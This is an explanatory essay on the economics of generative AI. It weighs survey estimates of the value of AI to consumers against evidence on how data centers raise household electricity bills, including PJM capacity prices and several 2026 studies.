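The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to customers.

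Nordhaus did not study individual inventions. He reasoned that if innovators keep nothing, prices fall as fast as costs, and if they keep something, prices fall more slowly and profits rise. From the way prices and profits moved with productivity across American business, he estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of what an innovation saves. He assumed that imitation then erodes their portion by about 20 percent a year. A simplified formula shows how these numbers combine:

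innovator's part = first-year part × d ÷ (d + yearly erosion)

Here d is the discount rate on future gains, after allowing for growth. A d of 9 percent gives 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 2.2 percent.

The main problem with applying the 2 percent figure to AI is that it is an average over the whole economy, where most firms have many rivals. A market with a few large sellers could be very different. If a seller kept half of the savings at first and lost only 5 percent of its advantage each year, the same formula implies that it would keep about a third of the total value. Nvidia, with its very high profit margin, may be closer to that case than to the average. The estimate is therefore a reason to expect that customers will eventually gain a lot, but it does not show that they are getting 98 percent of the gains from AI.

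### What people would need to be paid

The price of a free product doesn't show how much people value it, so economists ask people how much they would accept to go without it. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) developed this approach for free digital goods. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI chatbots, surveying about 1,500 American users online in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026.

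Each person answered one question: would they give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a certain sum? The researchers chose the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The percentage of people who refused each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user. In March 2026 that was $124.50 a month, up from $98 the previous July. The total comes from multiplying by the number of users and by twelve months:

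$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value of generative AI to consumers at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion for July 2025. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the growth in those months came from new users.

Most users would accept far less than the average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month. In March 2026, half would have done so for about $11, up from roughly $3 in 2025. But 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers counted AI as worth $500 to each of them, which contributes $60 to the average, so this group of about 14 million people accounts for almost half of the measured gain.

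Collis compared a consumer surplus of $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 with $7 billion of American revenue, and calculated that consumers received about 93 percent of the gains. This gives Nordhaus less support than it appears to, because revenue is a poor measure of what owners gain. It leaves out chipmakers' profits and the rise in share prices, and it doesn't subtract costs. Some of the surplus would also disappear if loss-making companies such as OpenAI raised prices enough to cover their costs.

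### How far to trust the stated values

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, and people who answer a hypothetical question may name a price they would not stick to. Brynjolfsson (2025) describes a stricter version of the method, in which participants' answers have real consequences. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and three-quarters of the users surveyed had no paid subscription.

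Part of the value may also be counted as income, since almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs. If a freelance translator refuses $500 to give up AI for a month because it brings in $600 of extra work, the gain is already in the translator's income.

Each person also imagines quitting alone while everyone else keeps using AI. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted to be paid to quit TikTok by themselves, but on average would have paid to have everyone at their university, themselves included, quit. A student who would need $200 to stop using AI may partly fear falling behind classmates who still use it. That fear raises the measured surplus without making students as a group better off.

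Other features bias the estimate downward. It caps every answer at $500, counts only users aged 18 to 64, and probably misses much of the AI built into search engines and other services. The total could be far too high or far too low. The growth in stated values is more reliable than their level, because most of these biases affect every survey. The surveys do show that some people value AI highly and that a typical user values it modestly.

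### Who gets the benefit

*What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found the highest AI use at work among managers and professionals, especially in business, finance and computing, and the lowest in personal services. The Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited also found much higher use among highly educated workers.

Among people who use AI, income matters much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between having a college degree and how much users valued AI. Higher earners valued it more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how they used it. Frequency of use mattered most. The median value was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. About 29 percent of the users surveyed lived in households with incomes below $50,000.

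Consumer gains are therefore spread much more widely than gains from shares, about nine-tenths of which went to the richest tenth of households. The dollar figures may understate the benefit to poorer users, because someone short of money will accept a smaller payment to give up something equally useful.

### Prices in industries that use AI

Customers could also gain from AI without using it, if companies that use it charge less. Highfill and Samuels found lower prices in such industries, which is consistent with this, but many of the buyers are other businesses, which would have to pass the savings on for households to benefit. Lower fees for accounting or software do little for a family that spends most of its money on rent, food and transport. Any such savings have been too small to stop consumer prices from rising by about 3.7 percent a year.

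AI can also raise prices, because data centers compete with households for the same goods. Electricity is the best-studied example, and computer memory is another. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron said it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to focus on larger customers in faster-growing markets such as AI data centers.

### How data centers affect electricity bills

An electric bill has two main parts, supply and delivery. Supply is the cost of the electricity itself. In a competitive wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price that all of them receive. A new data center can require the use of a costlier plant, which raises the price for everybody.

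Some grid operators also run capacity markets, in which they pay plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity and the last one costs $30. Every unit gets that price, so customers pay $3,000. If data centers raise the need to 105 units and the last one costs $300, the bill rises to $31,500. The data centers pay $1,500 of it, and everyone else pays $30,000 for the same 100 units.

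At PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, the capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27 (Sherman 2026, *Data centers and your electric bills*). The price in the next auction was about $333, and would have been nearly $530 without a temporary cap (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara 2026, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*). PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

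High capacity prices are meant to encourage companies to build power plants. But new plants take years to build and connect, and in the meantime the owners of existing plants receive more money for the same service. Much of the extra money households pay therefore goes to another group of shareholders. The auctions also depend on forecasts, so customers can end up paying for data centers that nobody ever builds.

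Delivery charges pay for the grid. Utilities recover the cost of new lines and substations from their customers, plus a return that regulators approve. A data center usually pays for its own connection, but the utility may spread the cost of larger upgrades over all its customers. In 2024, customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connected data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite.

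A large new customer can also lower delivery charges by sharing the cost of the existing grid. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center then buys another billion kilowatt-hours a year, the charge falls to about 9.5 cents if serving it adds $50 million a year to fixed costs, but rises to about 10.9 cents if it adds $200 million.

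### Why the estimates disagree

The strongest evidence that data centers have lowered bills comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) compared American states from 2015 to 2024. Data center companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centers appear to lower prices. To account for this, the researchers used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to predict where data centers would be built, because fiber-optic cables follow those roads. They estimate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6 percent. When they use data from those years alone, the estimate is half as large.

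*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for 2010 to 2024. It linked the arrival of data centers to the prices of individual utilities and found that residential rates rose by 2.1 percent. The increase was smaller where more of the grid's capacity came into use, which fits the example above. Utilities are a better unit of comparison than states because regulators set rates for each utility. The EPRI result also depends on the highway plan having no link to electricity prices except through data centers, after adjusting for population, economic output and region. The effect of data centers on electricity prices before 2025 was probably small, and its direction is uncertain.

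Comparing states also misses much of what has happened since the EPRI data end. PJM's higher capacity prices reached bills in June 2025, and they affect states with few data centers as well as Virginia, which has the most. Local comparisons also miss shared costs, because utilities spread their costs over areas much larger than a ZIP code. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found that bills were only $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center, and the difference shrank in a closer comparison.

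Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulate which power plants would have run without data centers. They estimate that data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 percent nationally. Generation accounts for about half of the retail price, so bills would rise by 1 to 3 percent. The model does not cover capacity payments or the grid. They predict that by 2028 wholesale prices will be about 20 percent higher with moderate construction, and 50 percent higher if companies build every data center they have announced and run them all at full power, a scenario they consider highly implausible.

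Storm repairs, wildfire prevention, old equipment and natural gas prices have raised electricity bills, along with data centers. Utility Dive (2026) reports that average rates rose 2.6 percent after inflation in 2025. In Illinois, Sherman's consumer group, the Citizens Utility Board, blames record capacity prices for most of a 29 to 50 percent rise in supply prices over two years. Sherman says capacity makes up about 20 percent of supply costs. If capacity cost almost nothing before, its increase could explain most of a 29 percent rise, but only a little over half of a 50 percent rise.

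### Making data centers pay

Many states and utilities have begun to charge data centers separately. E3's *Large loads and data centers* counts 25 utilities in 19 states with special rates for them. These rates increasingly include minimum charges, long contracts and collateral, which protect other customers if a company asks for a large connection and then uses little power. In March 2026, seven technology companies also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

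If most of the increase in household electricity costs comes through wholesale prices, charging data center companies for the grid addresses only the smaller part. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 data center projects planned for completion in Texas by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 68 percent of that came from wholesale prices. New gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Requiring companies to supply their own power therefore looks more effective than charging them only for the grid.

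PJM proposed something similar in August 2026, subject to federal approval. Starting in June 2027, large new users without their own capacity would face power cuts when the grid is under strain. PJM would also stop buying capacity for these users, so their demand would no longer push up the price for households (Chilsen 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). The plan relies on states to decide who pays any compensation for the power cuts.

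### Gains and costs per household

Consumers for Better Grid's *Real Solutions Rising Bills* (2026), a campaign website, says that higher capacity costs added $16 to $20 a month to PJM bills in June 2025. If data centers caused 46 percent of that increase, in line with the market monitor's estimate for the four auctions, they cost a household $7 to $9 a month. The table compares this with the other estimates. It applies estimates given only as percentages to a $150 monthly bill, and the Texas figure assumes that a household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

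| | Gain or cost per year |
|---|---|
| Stated value of AI, average user | $1,494 gain |
| Stated value of AI, median user | $137 gain |
| Lower rates, 2019–2024 (Watten and colleagues) | $108 gain |
| Higher wholesale prices so far (Kay and colleagues) | $18 to $54 cost |
| Higher rates, 2010–2024 (Meeks and colleagues) | $38 cost |
| PJM capacity charges | $84 to $108 cost |
| Texas projection for 2030 (Zhou and colleagues) | $197 cost |

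Averaged over all American households, the stated gains of $183 billion a year come to about $1,300 each, more than ten times what data centers add to a PJM household's capacity charges. But for a PJM household with one typical user, the gain and the cost are similar. Households actually pay the charges, whereas the gains are based on answers to a survey question. Not all of the cost is due to AI, because data centers also run video streaming, online shopping and ordinary business software.

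People who don't use AI, about 44 percent of adults in late 2025, also pay the higher electric bills. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity, and Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that 24 percent of households could not pay an electric bill in full in 2024. The studies of AI's value and of electricity costs cover different people, so they cannot show how many households lose overall. That would require a survey that records both a household's electric bill and its use of AI.
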